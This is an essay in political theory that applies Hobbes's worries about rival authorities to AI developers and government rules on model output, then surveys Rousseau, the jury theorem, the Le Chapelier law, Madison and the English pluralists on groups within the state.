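Hobbes's argument about two masters applies only to a rival who claims jurisdiction. A priest who says that paying a tax is a sin is issuing a command, whereas a chatbot that says the tax is unwise is only giving advice. Hobbes draws this distinction in chapter 42, where he writes that the apostles were "our schoolmasters, and not our commanders". A developer can publish rules for a model's behaviour without claiming jurisdiction. But it would be doing so if it claimed a right to disregard the law whenever it judged that humanity's safety required this, which would be equivalent to the indirect power Bellarmine claimed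 for the pope.

The fear of hell is part of Hobbes's explanation of why people would side with the clergy against the sovereign. An AI developer can't threaten hell, so it has no punishment to match the sovereign's power to execute. It could close a user's account, which might badly hurt a business, but a guild could impose that sort of punishment too.

Hobbes has a second argument that needs neither. He writes that people's actions come from their opinions, so they will disobey the sovereign if they come to believe that obeying will hurt them more than disobeying. By this argument, anyone who shapes opinion on a large scale is a danger, whether or not he claims to command. This is why Hobbes worried about ancient historians, even though they were long dead and claimed no jurisdiction. The argument covers AI developers, but it also covers newspapers and novelists, so accepting it means accepting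 very broad censorship.

Competition weakens this second argument. If one company's model generated messages urging people not to pay their taxes, they could consult another company's model. Hobbes's favorable remarks about people choosing their own preachers suggest that he saw some safety in having a choice, although he also thought that rival teachers could split a country into factions. Competition offers no protection if the models give the same answer on the point that matters, as they might if their makers write similar rules. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to the best models, suppliers can tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for.

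So an AI developer today looks much more like one of Hobbes's universities than like his Pope, but it still falls within the area he wanted the sovereign to control.

### Governments and what models say

China has come closer to Hobbes's remedy than the United States has. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also go through a security assessment and register their algorithms, so the state controls who may offer these services, though it does not write the answers.

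In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order covers what the government buys, and says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. The government is rather like a king who picks his own chaplain and leaves the parishes alone. But a company could decide that training one model to the government's taste is cheaper than training two, and the public would then get that model too. Officials, like the companies, also have to judge what counts as neutral.

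The persuasion experiments strengthen the liberal objection to Hobbes's remedy. A government that decided what every model could argue would gain the AI's advantage over the debaters, with no competitor to correct it. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write short, slow messages, so a less dangerous rule might limit how much a model may say in a political conversation without deciding what it says. People who wanted long answers would object, and someone would still have to define a political conversation. But the rule would curb the developers' influence without making the government supreme pastor.

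## Rousseau's case against associations within the state

Hobbes wanted the sovereign to control teaching because subjects with the wrong opinions may stop obeying. Opinions mattered even more to Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778), a philosopher from Geneva, because in his ideal state the citizens make the laws. Like *Leviathan*, *The Social Contract* (1762) starts from an agreement among individuals and ends with a sovereign whom no law binds. But Rousseau's sovereign is the whole body of citizens, meeting in person to vote. A group that sways its members' votes therefore damages the sovereign, even if it has no soldiers or money.

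### The general will and the will of all

Rousseau sets out the argument in *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, the third chapter of Book II. He distinguishes the *general will*, which concerns only the common interest, from the *will of all*, which is the sum of what citizens want for themselves. He holds that the general will is always right, but that the people can be mistaken about what it requires, so a vote can go wrong.

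Rousseau says that the general will is what remains when one takes away from the private wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another". He gives no example, but suppose that nine households behind a dyke must decide how much each will pay to repair it, and that £10 each would serve them all best. Households on high ground want to pay less and those on low ground want to pay more, so their proposals run from £6 to £14 in steps of £1. If they adopt the middle proposal, they choose £10, even though most of them proposed an amount that favoured their own interest.

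This works only if private interests lean about equally in both directions. If seven of the nine households lived on high ground, the middle proposal would probably be too low, even if nobody had conspired. Rousseau relies on the differences being numerous and small. He wanted a small state whose citizens were roughly equal in wealth, which would help. He also requires that citizens have adequate information and "no communication one with another" when they deliberate.

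### What happens when a group votes as one

Now suppose that the five households proposing the least meet beforehand and agree to propose £6. The middle proposal becomes £6, although one of the five thought £10 was right and proposed £6 out of loyalty. The small differences among the five have disappeared from the count, so the four higher proposals no longer offset the lower ones.

Rousseau calls such a group a *partial association*. Its will is general for its members but particular in relation to the state. He says each association then in effect casts a single vote, however many members it has. If one association outweighs all the others, the result is "a single difference", and a private opinion becomes law.

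Rousseau thinks even unselfish members of an association can be bad citizens. In the *Discourse on Political Economy* (in *The Social Contract and Discourses*), he gives the examples of a devout priest, a brave soldier and a zealous senator. He thinks duty to the larger society should come first, but that people feel more strongly attached to smaller groups.

The *Discourse* also counts more things as associations than Hobbes did. Hobbes thought a group is one person only if somebody acts for it. Rousseau thinks any people with a common interest form a smaller society, whether or not it has officers or a name. This makes his analysis more realistic but his remedy harder to apply, because the households on high ground would still share an interest even if the state forbade them to meet.

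### No associations, or many equal ones

Rousseau's first choice is a state with no partial associations, so that each citizen thinks "only his own thoughts". He credits this system to Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, where boys shared a common education and men ate at common tables.

If associations exist, he says it is best to have "as many as possible" and to keep them from becoming unequal. In the dyke example, three groups of three households might each propose their middle figure, giving £7, £10 and £13, and the village would again choose £10. Equal groups can cancel each other out as individuals do, but a mistake by one group matters more because there are fewer groups than individuals.

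Rousseau's models for this second remedy are Solon of Athens and two early kings of Rome, Numa and Servius. In Book IV he says that one of Rome's three original tribes kept growing as foreigners joined it, and that Servius replaced the tribes with new ones based on where people lived. Rousseau doesn't say what he admired in Numa. But Plutarch, whom he had read since childhood, reports that Numa weakened the split between Romans and Sabines by dividing the people into guilds. If Rousseau had this in mind, he was treating the creation of many associations as a way to control them.

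### The government as an association

The government is the one association that Rousseau can neither abolish nor multiply. The citizens make general laws, but somebody has to apply them to particular people, and he gives this job to a separate body.

In *Of the Social Contract, Part 2*, Rousseau finds three wills in every magistrate: his private will, the will he shares with his fellow magistrates, and the will of the people. Rousseau calls the second the corporate will. It has the same structure as the will of a guild, since it is general in relation to the government and particular in relation to the state. A magistrate deciding whether to expose a colleague's fraud ought to think of the public first, but Rousseau expects that he will naturally think first of himself, then of his colleagues, and last of the public.

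Rousseau doesn't want to remove the corporate will entirely, because magistrates with nothing in common could not act together. But he expects the government eventually to seize power from the people, just as old age destroys a body. To delay this, since it can't be prevented, he says the citizens should meet at fixed times without needing the government's permission. They should begin by voting on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it in the same hands.

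Hobbes worried much less about this. He thought a sovereign could safely use generals and judges as long as they answered to him. But on Rousseau's account, a state that takes over a troublesome company moves its managers from one partial association into a stronger one.

### A calculation with 101 voters

In *Rousseau's General Will*, Grofman and Feld (1988) explain Rousseau's fear of factions with the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns questions with a right answer, such as which of two laws would better serve everyone. If voters are right more often than not and judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

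If 101 citizens are each right 55 per cent of the time, on average 55 or 56 of them will be right, and 51 are enough to carry the vote. Adding the chances that exactly 51 are right, exactly 52, and so on up to 101 gives the majority about an 84 per cent chance of being right.

Suppose the citizens form three equal blocs, each following a leader who is also right 55 per cent of the time. All three leaders are right in 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 16.6 per cent, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 40.8 per cent. The assembly is therefore right about 57 per cent of the time, hardly better than a single citizen's 55 per cent.

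In *13 theorems in search of truth*, Grofman, Owen and Feld list the assumptions behind the simplest form of the theorem. There are two options, only one is correct, and each is equally likely to be the correct one at the start. The majority decides, and the voters are equally competent and choose independently. The calculation for blocs also assumes that a bloc judges no better than one of its members. That assumption makes a large difference, as the third row of this table shows.

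| How the citizens vote | Assembly is right if each citizen is right 55% of the time | Assembly is right if each citizen is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 101 citizens, separately | 84% | 16% |
| Three equal blocs, each following one leader | 57% | 43% |
| Three blocs of 33, each following its own majority | 81% | 19% |

A bloc of 33 that holds an internal vote is right about 72 per cent of the time, so three such blocs do almost as well as citizens voting separately. David Estlund raised this possibility in a debate with Grofman and Feld, published as *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989). Grofman and Feld reply that if everyone is equally competent and right more than half the time, blocs can never improve on a simple majority. They concede that the loss can be small, and with nine voters in three internally democratic groups it is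 never much more than two percentage points.

The loss is larger when one faction controls the assembly. If nine voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 73 per cent of the time. If five of them form a faction and vote together as its majority decides, the assembly is right only 68 per cent of the time. In the worst case that Grofman and Feld describe, two people control a group of three, which controls a group of five, which controls the nine, and so on. The assembly is then no more reliable than its average member, however large it gets.

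Voters who differ in ability complicate this. Suppose three of the nine are right 90 per cent of the time and the other six 60 per cent. If all nine vote separately, the majority is right 91 per cent of the time. A ruling bloc of the three best voters and two others would raise that figure to 94 per cent, while a bloc of five weaker voters would lower it to 68 per cent. So a faction can help if it gives more weight to people who know more.

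### Why critics doubt that Rousseau meant this

Estlund thinks the calculation misses Rousseau's main complaint, which is that members of a faction ask whether a law is good for their group, when other citizens ask whether it is good for the state. Rousseau says in Book IV that a man who sells his vote makes the same error, because he says what benefits some man or party instead of what benefits the state. If voters are answering different questions, there is no reason to expect that counting their answers will reveal the truth.

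In the same exchange, Jeremy Waldron points out that the theorem also works in reverse. If citizens are right less than half the time, as can happen when they share a prejudice, a bigger electorate does worse. The last column of the table shows that three blocs would then do better than separate voters. Waldron thinks Rousseau expected people in large societies to judge badly, since Rousseau calls the people a "blind multitude" that rarely knows what is good for it.

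Two other objections are more fundamental. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) argues that, for Rousseau, the majority's opinion determines what the general will is. If so, there is no separate right answer for the majority to find, and the theorem doesn't apply. In *Factions in Rousseau's du contrat social and federal representation* (2007), Bovens and Beisbart call the jury theorem reading of Rousseau tempting but inconsistent with crucial passages.

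Some critics take Rousseau's remark about citizens having no communication to mean that he opposed debate. Estlund and Waldron disagree. Estlund notes that Rousseau says only that the decision would always be good without communication, which leaves open whether it could also be good with communication. Waldron suggests that "communication" here means intrigue, because the next sentence is about factions. He also argues that discussion is compatible with Condorcet's theorem, since a voter convinced by a neighbour still judges for himself, unlike one who copies the neighbour's vote.

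Estlund's reading fits the chapter best. Rousseau complains that associations reduce the number of votes, which supports Grofman and Feld's reading. But that loss alone would not justify his Spartan ideal of a state without associations, since democratic blocs lower the assembly's reliability only from 84 to 81 per cent. The damage is much worse if the blocs also pursue their own interests, and more careful voting inside a bloc would then only help it get what it wants.

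### Where Hobbes and Rousseau give opposite advice

Hobbes feared that groups would divide the state's force, whereas Rousseau feared that they would distort its judgement, so they give opposite advice about how many groups there should be. Suppose a state has five guilds with a thousand members each. Rousseau would rather have fifty guilds with a hundred members each, because no guild could then come close to winning a vote. Hobbes, who complained of "the great number" of corporations, would object to the extra treasuries and sets of officers.

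They agree about a group that outgrows all the others. Hobbes's overgrown town can pay for its own army, and Rousseau's largest association can outvote everyone else. But they would not always recognise the same group as too large. A trading company with thirty shareholders and ten thousand soldiers has only thirty votes in Rousseau's assembly. An unarmed league of farmers with 60 per cent of the votes would be a disaster there, and a king on Hobbes's model could mostly ignore it. (Hobbes did worry about votes when the sovereign is an assembly, and treated members who met privately to steer it as a faction.)

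Rousseau is also stricter than Hobbes in principle. Hobbes thought lawful corporations did useful work and wanted charters to limit them, while Rousseau would prefer to have no associations within the state.

The two pieces of advice are compatible if a state applies them to different powers. It could let very few groups have soldiers or collect taxes, and let many recommend how to vote. The hard cases are groups that do both, such as a rich city with its own militia and its own party.

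### The French ban of 1791

France came close to trying Rousseau's first remedy during its revolution. The National Assembly had already abolished the guilds when the carpenters of Paris went on strike in April 1791. According to Wahnich's *Isolating Citizens*, they formed a Fraternal Union, declared that a day's work must pay at least 50 sous, and asked the city to arbitrate. The city refused, saying that employers and workers should settle wages between themselves.

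On 14 June the deputy Isaac Le Chapelier brought a bill to the Assembly. His speech is in the Archives parlementaires, under *Adoption du décret sur les assemblées de citoyens du même état*. He said that citizens in general should be free to assemble, but that members of one trade should not be free to assemble for their "pretended common interests". He argued that the state no longer contained any corporations, only the private interest of each individual and the general interest, and that nobody was allowed to inspire in citizens an "intermediate interest" between the two.

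The workers' societies said they existed to help members who were sick or unemployed. Le Chapelier answered that this was the nation's job. He said the guilds would come back because a relief fund needs regular meetings, officers and rules. He also said wages ought to be somewhat higher, and his listeners murmured.

CHNM's *Le Chapelier Law* gives the text, which barred people of the same trade from electing a president or secretary, keeping records or passing resolutions about their common interests. It also barred public bodies from accepting petitions in a trade's name. Anyone who led an agreement to fix wages or prices faced a fine of 500 livres and the loss of his political rights for a year. At 20 sous to the livre, the fine was 200 days' pay at the rate the carpenters had demanded. The law barred trade unions until 1884.

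One deputy, Gaultier-Biauzat, supported the bill but thought it might conflict with the freedom of assembly, and asked for one night to reflect. The Assembly refused. Someone else called out, "And the clubs?" Le Chapelier took up that question himself on 29 September, in a debate that the Archives parlementaires also record. He presented a report against the political clubs and warned of corporations that might become as dangerous as they had so far been useful.

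Rousseau's influence on Le Chapelier is plausible but unproven. Le Chapelier's words about an intermediate interest could almost be a summary of Rousseau's chapter, but he did not name Rousseau in his June speech. He also had reasons unrelated to *The Social Contract*, including a belief in free bargaining between individuals and a fear that agitators were using the workers to stir up unrest. Pénigaud de Mourgues and Salvat conclude in *Représenter la volonté générale* that politicians of the First Republic sincerely treated *The Social Contract* as an authority, but the Republic began more than a year after Le Chapelier's law.

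The law also followed Rousseau's plan poorly. Elected deputies passed it, and Rousseau did not think deputies could express the general will. On paper it treated employers and workers alike, but a few employers could agree on wages over dinner without a president or minutes, while hundreds of carpenters could hardly do so. Rousseau had warned in his *Discourse* that a society can exist without any visible form, and the ban mainly removed the visible ones.

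### Madison's reply

James Madison, one of the main framers of the United States Constitution, had already argued against this kind of ban in the essay reproduced in CSAC's *Federalist 10* (2024). He published it on 22 November 1787 to persuade New Yorkers to accept the Constitution. He doesn't mention Rousseau, but he answers him on almost every point.

Madison defines a faction as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who unite around a passion or interest that goes against other people's rights or the lasting interests of the community. A guild that harms nobody would therefore not be a faction. He says a state can either remove the causes of faction or control its effects, and that there are two ways to remove the causes.

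Madison considers two ways to remove the causes of faction. He calls the first, destroying liberty, "worse than the disease", because "liberty is to faction, what air is to fire", and nobody would want to abolish air just because fire needs it. The second is to give every citizen the same opinions and interests. Madison thinks this is impossible, because people reason imperfectly and differ in their abilities, and so acquire different amounts and kinds of property. Creditors and debtors will disagree about debts even if they never form a society.

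So Madison turns to the effects of faction. The majority can vote down a minority faction, but a majority faction is more dangerous because it can oppress people lawfully. His answer is a large republic with elected representatives. Such a republic will contain so many interests that a majority is less likely to share a motive for injustice, and if one does, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together.

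Madison's proposal is close to Rousseau's second remedy, since both want many groups so that none can dominate. But Rousseau wanted a small state and hoped that its votes would reveal the common good, while Madison wanted a large one and had a more modest aim, mainly to prevent any majority from trampling on the rest. Madison also relied partly on distance to keep people from combining, where Rousseau relied on citizens thinking alone. That argument has weakened now that people at opposite ends of a continent can organise within an hour.

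His treatment of minorities was weaker from the start. He thought ordinary voting would defeat them, but a rich company doesn't need the support of most citizens if it can win over a few legislators whom nobody else is watching.

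## The pluralist defence of groups against the sovereign state

Le Chapelier wanted nothing to stand between the citizen and the nation. Montesquieu, a French judge and political writer, had argued the opposite in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He thought a monarchy differed from a despotism because it had intermediate powers, mainly the nobility but also a clergy and towns with their own privileges. He argued that a king who abolished these powers would end up with either a popular state or a despotic one. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote after the revolution had abolished most of them. In *Democracy in America* (1835–40), he worried that equal citizens were each too weak to resist a government, and he hoped that associations could resist it as great noblemen once had. But he feared that manufacturers might become a new and harsh aristocracy.

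Both men valued these bodies for their effects. (Someone who hopes that AI companies will restrain an overbearing government reasons the same way.) A ruler could accept their whole argument and still abolish a guild that he thought did no good. The *pluralists*, a school of English writers in the early twentieth century, wanted to rule this out. They denied that other groups got their authority from the state, so a church or a trade union could have a right to exist even if it was of no use to the state.

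### Gierke on fellowships as real persons

The pluralists took much of their theory from Otto von Gierke (1841–1921), a German legal historian. He wrote a huge history of villages, guilds, towns and companies, all of which he called fellowships. He held that a fellowship is a real person with its own will, and that it acts through its officers much as a man acts through his mouth and hands. In a passage that Figgis quotes in *Churches in the Modern State* (1913), Gierke suggests that when the law recognises a group as a person, it gives the group only what its real nature already warrants.

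Gierke argued against two other theories. The differences are easiest to see in a small case, such as a rowing club with a hundred members and a boathouse.

| Theory | What the club is | Who owns the boathouse | How the club can change its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | An imaginary person that the state has created, with the committee as its guardian | The imaginary person | As far as the state allows |
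| Contract | A short name for a hundred people and their agreements | The hundred members | Strictly, only if they all agree |
| Real personality | A group with a will of its own | The club | By a decision of its own officers or meetings |

The fiction theory is usually paired with concession theory, which some readers also find in Hobbes. Figgis traces the fiction theory to Pope Innocent IV, a thirteenth-century church lawyer who had to classify a growing number of cathedral chapters and religious orders. Critics of the fiction theory joked that it filled the law with helpless idiots and their guardians, because an imaginary person can't think or act.

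Gierke thought two traditions had crowded out the fellowship. The first was Roman law, which dealt at length with the state and the private citizen but covered little in between. The English introduction to Gierke's *Political Theories of the Middle Age* recounts how lawyers brought Roman law into Germany from the late fifteenth century. No legislator ordered this, but princes who were consolidating their power found the new doctrines useful. Then philosophers such as Hobbes explained the state as the product of agreements between individuals. They were unlikely to see a guild or a church as anything more than that, which left only the individual and the state.

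Gierke's comparison of a group to a living body is hard to take literally, because a weaver, unlike a hand, can leave his guild or belong to a church as well. It is easier to believe that a group has a will, since a committee sometimes settles on a plan that none of its members would have chosen alone. But Hobbes could explain this too, by saying that the members authorised the committee and therefore own whatever it decides within its commission.

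### Maitland on groups without a charter

Frederic William Maitland (1850–1906), an English legal historian, translated part of Gierke's history in 1900 and wrote the introduction. He begins it by saying that the state and the corporation seem to be species of one genus, a likeness Hobbes had also noticed. Hobbes concluded that the sovereign must keep corporations firmly below him. Maitland doubted that lawyers should put an immeasurable gulf between the two, since corporations have turned into states. One of his examples is the company that became the puritan commonwealth of Massachusetts Bay soon after receiving its charter.

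Later in the introduction, Maitland imagines a German critic who complains that Hobbes compared corporations to ascarides. This is a slip, since Hobbes compared amateur politicians to these smaller worms.

Maitland's main contribution was to explain how English groups had used trusts to manage without charters. Suppose that forty Baptists in 1750 want a chapel. They transfer some land to four trustees, who become its legal owners, but a court will make the trustees use it for the chapel. When a trustee dies, someone replaces him, and the congregation can go on for centuries without becoming a corporation. Clubs, the Stock Exchange and whole presbyterian churches were organised this way.

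Maitland developed the point in essays written between 1900 and 1904 and collected in *State, Trust and Corporation*. Figgis takes the example of the Inns of Court, the barristers' societies, from one of these essays. The Inns always refused to incorporate, because trusts gave them most of the benefits of incorporation without the restrictions. The arrangement had dangers, though. The members of Serjeants' Inn, another lawyers' society, were able to treat its property as their own and divide it among themselves.

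English lawyers said that an unincorporated club was only its members, who owned everything jointly. Maitland asked whether they really believed this. When a man joined a club, nobody transferred a share of the armchairs to him, and he didn't transfer one back when he resigned. In practice, people behaved as if the club owned the furniture. This is a good argument against the contract theory. But the same history suggests that groups could flourish without the law recognising them as persons, although they still needed the state's judges to deal with dishonest trustees.

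### Figgis on the community of communities

John Neville Figgis (1866–1919) was an Anglican priest and historian. His *Churches in the Modern State* began as lectures to the clergy of Gloucester in 1911. He thought lawyers saw society as a "sand-heap of individuals" facing a single state, when in fact people live in an "ascending hierarchy of groups". A man belongs to a family, a school, a town, a union and perhaps a church, and these change what he wants as well as what he does. The state created none of these groups, and Figgis calls the state a *communitas communitatum*, a community of communities.

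He thought groups should be subject to the law. The state could ask a society to register and show that it had a constitution, and it had to stop groups from wronging each other or their members. But he distinguished regulating a group's life from being its source, and compared denying that life to slavery.

His main example of the opposite view is Émile Combes, the French prime minister who enforced the 1901 law on associations. The law required people to get the government's permission to live together in a religious community, and the government nearly always refused. Combes wrote that there could be "no rights except the right of the State". Le Chapelier had said much the same about trades 110 years earlier.

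Figgis also describes Bismarck's attempt in the 1870s to break the Pope's hold over German Catholics. The Prussian government imprisoned bishops for long periods, but the Catholics stayed loyal to Rome and Bismarck eventually gave way. Figgis was a churchman defending churches, so his accounts of their persecutions should be read with some caution. He is more believable about Bismarck because he took the Pope's side even though he thought the Pope's claims preposterous.

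### The Free Church of Scotland case

The case that mattered most to Figgis concerned Protestants. The Free Church of Scotland was formed in 1843 by a large party who left the established church because they would not accept civil courts interfering in spiritual matters. In 1900 the overwhelming majority of the Free Church joined the United Presbyterians to form the United Free Church. The small minority who refused, nicknamed the Wee Frees, claimed all the Free Church's property.

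The Wee Frees made two main arguments. They said the new church had loosened the strict Calvinist doctrine on which the Free Church stood. They also said the Free Church's founders had still believed in an established church when they left the existing one, whereas the United Presbyterians thought churches should depend on voluntary support. The Wee Frees concluded that the majority had abandoned the Free Church's principles and had no right to take its buildings and funds.

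In 1904 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed with them. The judges treated the property as a trust for people who held certain beliefs and awarded all of it to the minority. Two judges, Lord Macnaghten and Lord Lindley, disagreed. Macnaghten asked whether the Free Church had been from birth "a dead branch, and not a living Church".

Richard Haldane, the barrister for the united church, argued that a church's identity lies in its continuous life and not in its doctrine. But the judges wanted to know whether the doctrine had changed, so he also tried to persuade them that Calvinism and its rival, Arminianism, were compatible from a higher philosophical standpoint. He told one of them, Lord James of Hereford, that James was assuming an anthropomorphic idea of God. James replied that until then he "had not the slightest idea" of it. Figgis enjoyed the comedy, but his point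 was that the judges had said they would stay out of theology, and their own approach forced them to decide a theological question.

The judgment caused riots in several places. Figgis reports the view that enforcing it would have taken something like a civil war. In 1905 Parliament passed an Act under which commissioners divided the property between the two sides as they thought fair, whatever the judges had decided.

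Figgis thought the case showed that English lawyers couldn't imagine a church as a living society. He believed the judges should have accepted any change that the church's constitutional authority approved and declared to be in the spirit of the society, "and no further question asked". This would give a church's leaders final authority over the limits of their own power. Hobbes had objected to the same arrangement in the Pope's claim to judge for himself when he might depose a king.

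Figgis also supplies an argument that the Wee Frees could have used against the majority. Elsewhere in the lectures he complains about clergymen who stay in a church whose beliefs they reject, and says that nobody would expect to be president of a Tariff Reform club while campaigning for free trade. If such a club voted to support free trade, members who had paid for its rooms to promote tariffs would have a reasonable grievance.

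Haldane had a better answer to them. He said the founders had first set up a church with power over its own doctrine, and then collected property for it to use. If so, the donors had in effect agreed that the doctrine might change. This argument would have been enough for the majority to win, but it rests on what people agreed to in the 1840s, not on the church being a real person.

A follower of Hobbes would instead have seen the case as an example of sovereignty, since Parliament ended the deadlock between the church and the court by reallocating property that the highest court had just awarded. A pluralist could reply that Parliament acted because Scottish Presbyterians would not accept the judgment, and that a sovereign who has to give way to a church is not as supreme as he claims.

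### Taff Vale and the price of recognition

Being treated as a real body could be expensive for a trade union. In 1900 railwaymen on the Taff Vale line in South Wales went on strike, and the company sued their union. Parliament had deliberately not made unions corporations, and for a generation people had supposed that nobody could claim a union's funds as compensation for what its agents did. In 1901 the House of Lords held that the company could sue the union, which eventually paid £23,000 in damages. Parliament reversed the result in the Trade Disputes Act of 1906.

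Maitland had anticipated the question in his introduction, written some months before the first ruling in the case. He doubted that a union with its own property should escape liability by pleading that it did not exist. Figgis likewise thought the judges had recognised, even if they hadn't said so, that a union has a unity of life and action which exists whether or not people mention it.

This was hardly a victory for group freedom. The unions had been freer when the law did not recognise them as bodies. A union could now be made to pay damages as a body, but it could not freely decide how to spend its own money. In the Osborne judgment of 1909, the Lords stopped unions from spending their funds on members of Parliament, which Figgis blamed on the old habit of seeing only individuals.

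### Laski on sovereignty as obedience

Figgis mostly wanted the sovereign to leave groups alone, but Harold Laski (1893–1950), a political theorist who taught at Harvard and then in London, questioned whether there was a sovereign at all. In "The Personality of Associations" (1916), Laski describes the lawyers' view that only the state can make a body a person. He then discusses unincorporated bodies whose unity a court may still have to recognise in fairness, and calls the result a sovereignty "that is but doubtfully sovereign".

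In *Studies in the Problem of Sovereignty* (1917), Harold Laski used episodes such as the 1843 split in the Church of Scotland and Bismarck's defeat in his struggle with the Catholic Church to argue that sovereignty is only the obedience a body can win. Parliament may pass any law it likes, but it cannot make church ministers obey if they would rather leave their churches. Churches and unions also win obedience, so the state differs from them in how much it wins and has no automatic claim to come first.

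Hobbes would have accepted much of this, since he thought a king's power rested on what his subjects believed. But he concluded that the sovereign should have no competitors because obedience is so easily lost, while Laski concluded that a government should have to earn obedience.

Laski's test identifies who is obeyed, not who deserves to be. If a mine owner's private guards obeyed him instead of the courts, he would also hold a share of sovereignty by this test. Laski therefore also needed a moral argument. In *The Foundations of Sovereignty, and Other Essays* (1921), he says that when a person's loyalties conflict, it is safer and better for the community if their instructed conscience decides. Hobbes had put letting individual conscience decide near the top of his list of seditious doctrines.

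Laski also gives practical reasons for dividing power. He says officials at the centre apply uniform solutions to things that aren't uniform, and that industry wastes the experience of workers who have no say in running it. He wants a federal system that divides power by function as well as territory, so that the mines would have their own government, as Massachusetts does.

### Who protects members from their group

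The pluralists had less to say about people whose own group treats them badly. Figgis describes a London club that raised its subscription and expelled a member who refused to pay the extra. The courts sided with the member, because the club had agreed on a price when it elected him. Figgis objects that such a member could enjoy every improvement without paying his share. His complaint is fair for club dues, but the courts' reasoning also protected the trade unionists in the Osborne case, who did not want their money to support politicians they opposed.

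An encyclopaedia entry, *Figgis, John Neville*, says that for Figgis a group's authority comes from the consent of its members. Consent means a good deal in a musical club, which people can easily leave, less in a union that controls access to a trade, and very little in a family, since children don't choose theirs. Figgis would let the state intervene against injustice, but someone then has to decide what counts as injustice inside a church, and he had wanted judges to ask no further questions.

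One of his examples is awkward for him. To show that local bodies have a real life of their own, he says that Parliament, though legally supreme, did not dare to override a South African immigration law that did "a manifest injustice" to other British subjects. This gave the people wronged by the law a reason to want a stronger sovereign.

### Who settles conflicts between groups

Figgis admits that "a strong power above them is needed" to keep the peace between groups. Laski likewise concedes in *The Foundations of Sovereignty* that where the interests of producers and consumers meet, "some mechanism of ultimate adjustment will be needed". Hobbes would say that whoever makes the final adjustment is the sovereign.

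A pluralist can answer that an umpire has the last word on the rules of cricket without having created either team. This is a good reply to concession theory, because the power to settle disputes doesn't include the power to create the parties. It is a weaker reply to Hobbes's main argument, because someone must also decide which disputes belong to the umpire, and an umpire who decides that for himself has no clear limit on his power. Federal constitutions try to avoid the problem by dividing the final say. But Figgis, who thought the American states had largely rejected the idea of a single sovereign, concedes that their civil war seems to have proved the contrary.

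Laski moved away from pluralism. In *A Grammar of Politics* (1925) he gave the state the job of coordinating other bodies. By the late 1930s he was a Marxist and thought that the pluralists, himself included, had not seen clearly enough that the state served the class that owned property, though he had already written in 1921 that a small group of owners controlled political power. He still did not share Hobbes's view, but he decided that groups could not be free until the owners lost control of the state, which made controlling the state much more important than he had once thought.

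### Whether real personality matters

David Runciman's history of the movement, *Pluralism and the Personality of the State* (1997), traces the pluralists' beliefs that groups could have personalities of their own and that the state was only one group among many and therefore not sovereign.

Groups could be real persons and still be subject to the state. Hobbes never doubted that human beings were real, and he put all of them under the sovereign. If every lasting group is a real person, then so is the state, and it may be a much larger one. Maitland noticed that some philosophers already credited the state with "the" real will, not just one will among others. Gierke's theory also allows a smaller organism to be part of a higher one.

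Real personality matters more in narrower disputes, such as whether a church can revise its creed or a railway company can sue a union. Even in these, a court can often reach the same result without it, judging by Haldane's argument about the founders' agreement. The pluralists' stronger points against Hobbes are the historical ones, that groups have often formed without the state's permission and that people will sometimes go to prison for them.

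### Whether the defence covers business corporations

Figgis knew that readers might find it odd to defend the rights of corporations when the country was, in his words, "groaning under their tyranny". He replied that he objected to the lawyers' theory of corporations, not to their existence. This does not address concerns about what companies do. d'Errico, writing for a campaign site, says that Maitland's idea would let the law side with the corporation against the state. The idea could be used that way, but Maitland also used it to argue that groups should pay for the harm they do.

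Maitland noticed that the theory might extend to companies. By his time, one man could form a company with six associates who did little more than sign the papers. Maitland asked whether, if a religious order has a real will, such a company has one too, separate from the wills of its seven members. Anyone who hesitates to say it does needs a way to distinguish companies from churches.

In *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), David Ciepley argues that business corporations are "franchise governments" rather than voluntary associations of property owners who have made a contract. Private investors organise and finance them, but the state gives them their legal personality and their directors the authority to govern.

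If ten people each put £1,000 into a mill as ordinary partners, one of them may be able to demand his money back, or his personal creditors may pursue his part of the business when he goes bankrupt, and the others may have to sell the looms. If the mill is a corporation, he can sell his shares, but neither he nor his creditors can take out a loom. *Ernst Freund as Precursor of the Rational Study of Corporate Law* credits Freund, an American legal scholar, with seeing in 1897 that the corporate form protects property against both outsiders and insiders who defect. The investors can make promises to each other, but they can't by themselves take away the rights of creditors who never agreed to them.

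Maitland's history of the trust provides a reply. English traders had found that they could use trust deeds to set up large companies without a charter, with shares for sale and some limit on liability. An Act of 1862 then prohibited large unregistered trading partnerships, while allowing any seven people to form a company for a lawful purpose. Maitland thought the state now made corporations only in the sense that it makes marriages, by requiring people to go to a registry. On this view, Parliament replaced something traders had built for themselves, so calling the result a privilege is misleading.

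The reply shows that people can organise a large business without a grant from the state, but not that they can get all the protections of a modern company. Under a trust deed, the directors had to warn each lender that he could look only to the company's own funds, but they could not give that warning in advance to a pedestrian injured by the company's cart. So Ciepley seems right that the state provides something valuable, and it can attach conditions to limited liability without attacking anyone's freedom to associate. But withdrawing the legal form might not break up the group behind it. Maitland pointed to the great American business trusts, some of which acted as single bodies without being corporations.

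Companies also differ from the groups Figgis defended because those groups shape their members' lives, while an investor may own a share for only an afternoon. A company does shape the lives of its employees, but they usually have no vote for its directors. Laski wanted employees to help govern their industry, so his pluralism is a better defence of miners than of the company that owns the mine.

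## The East India Company as a corporation that became a state

Maitland pointed out that corporations have sometimes turned into states, and gave Massachusetts as an example. The English East India Company is a much larger one. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 to trade with Asia. Two centuries later it governed much of India with an army bigger than Britain's. It stopped trading in the 1830s, lost its territory in 1858 and was dissolved in 1874.

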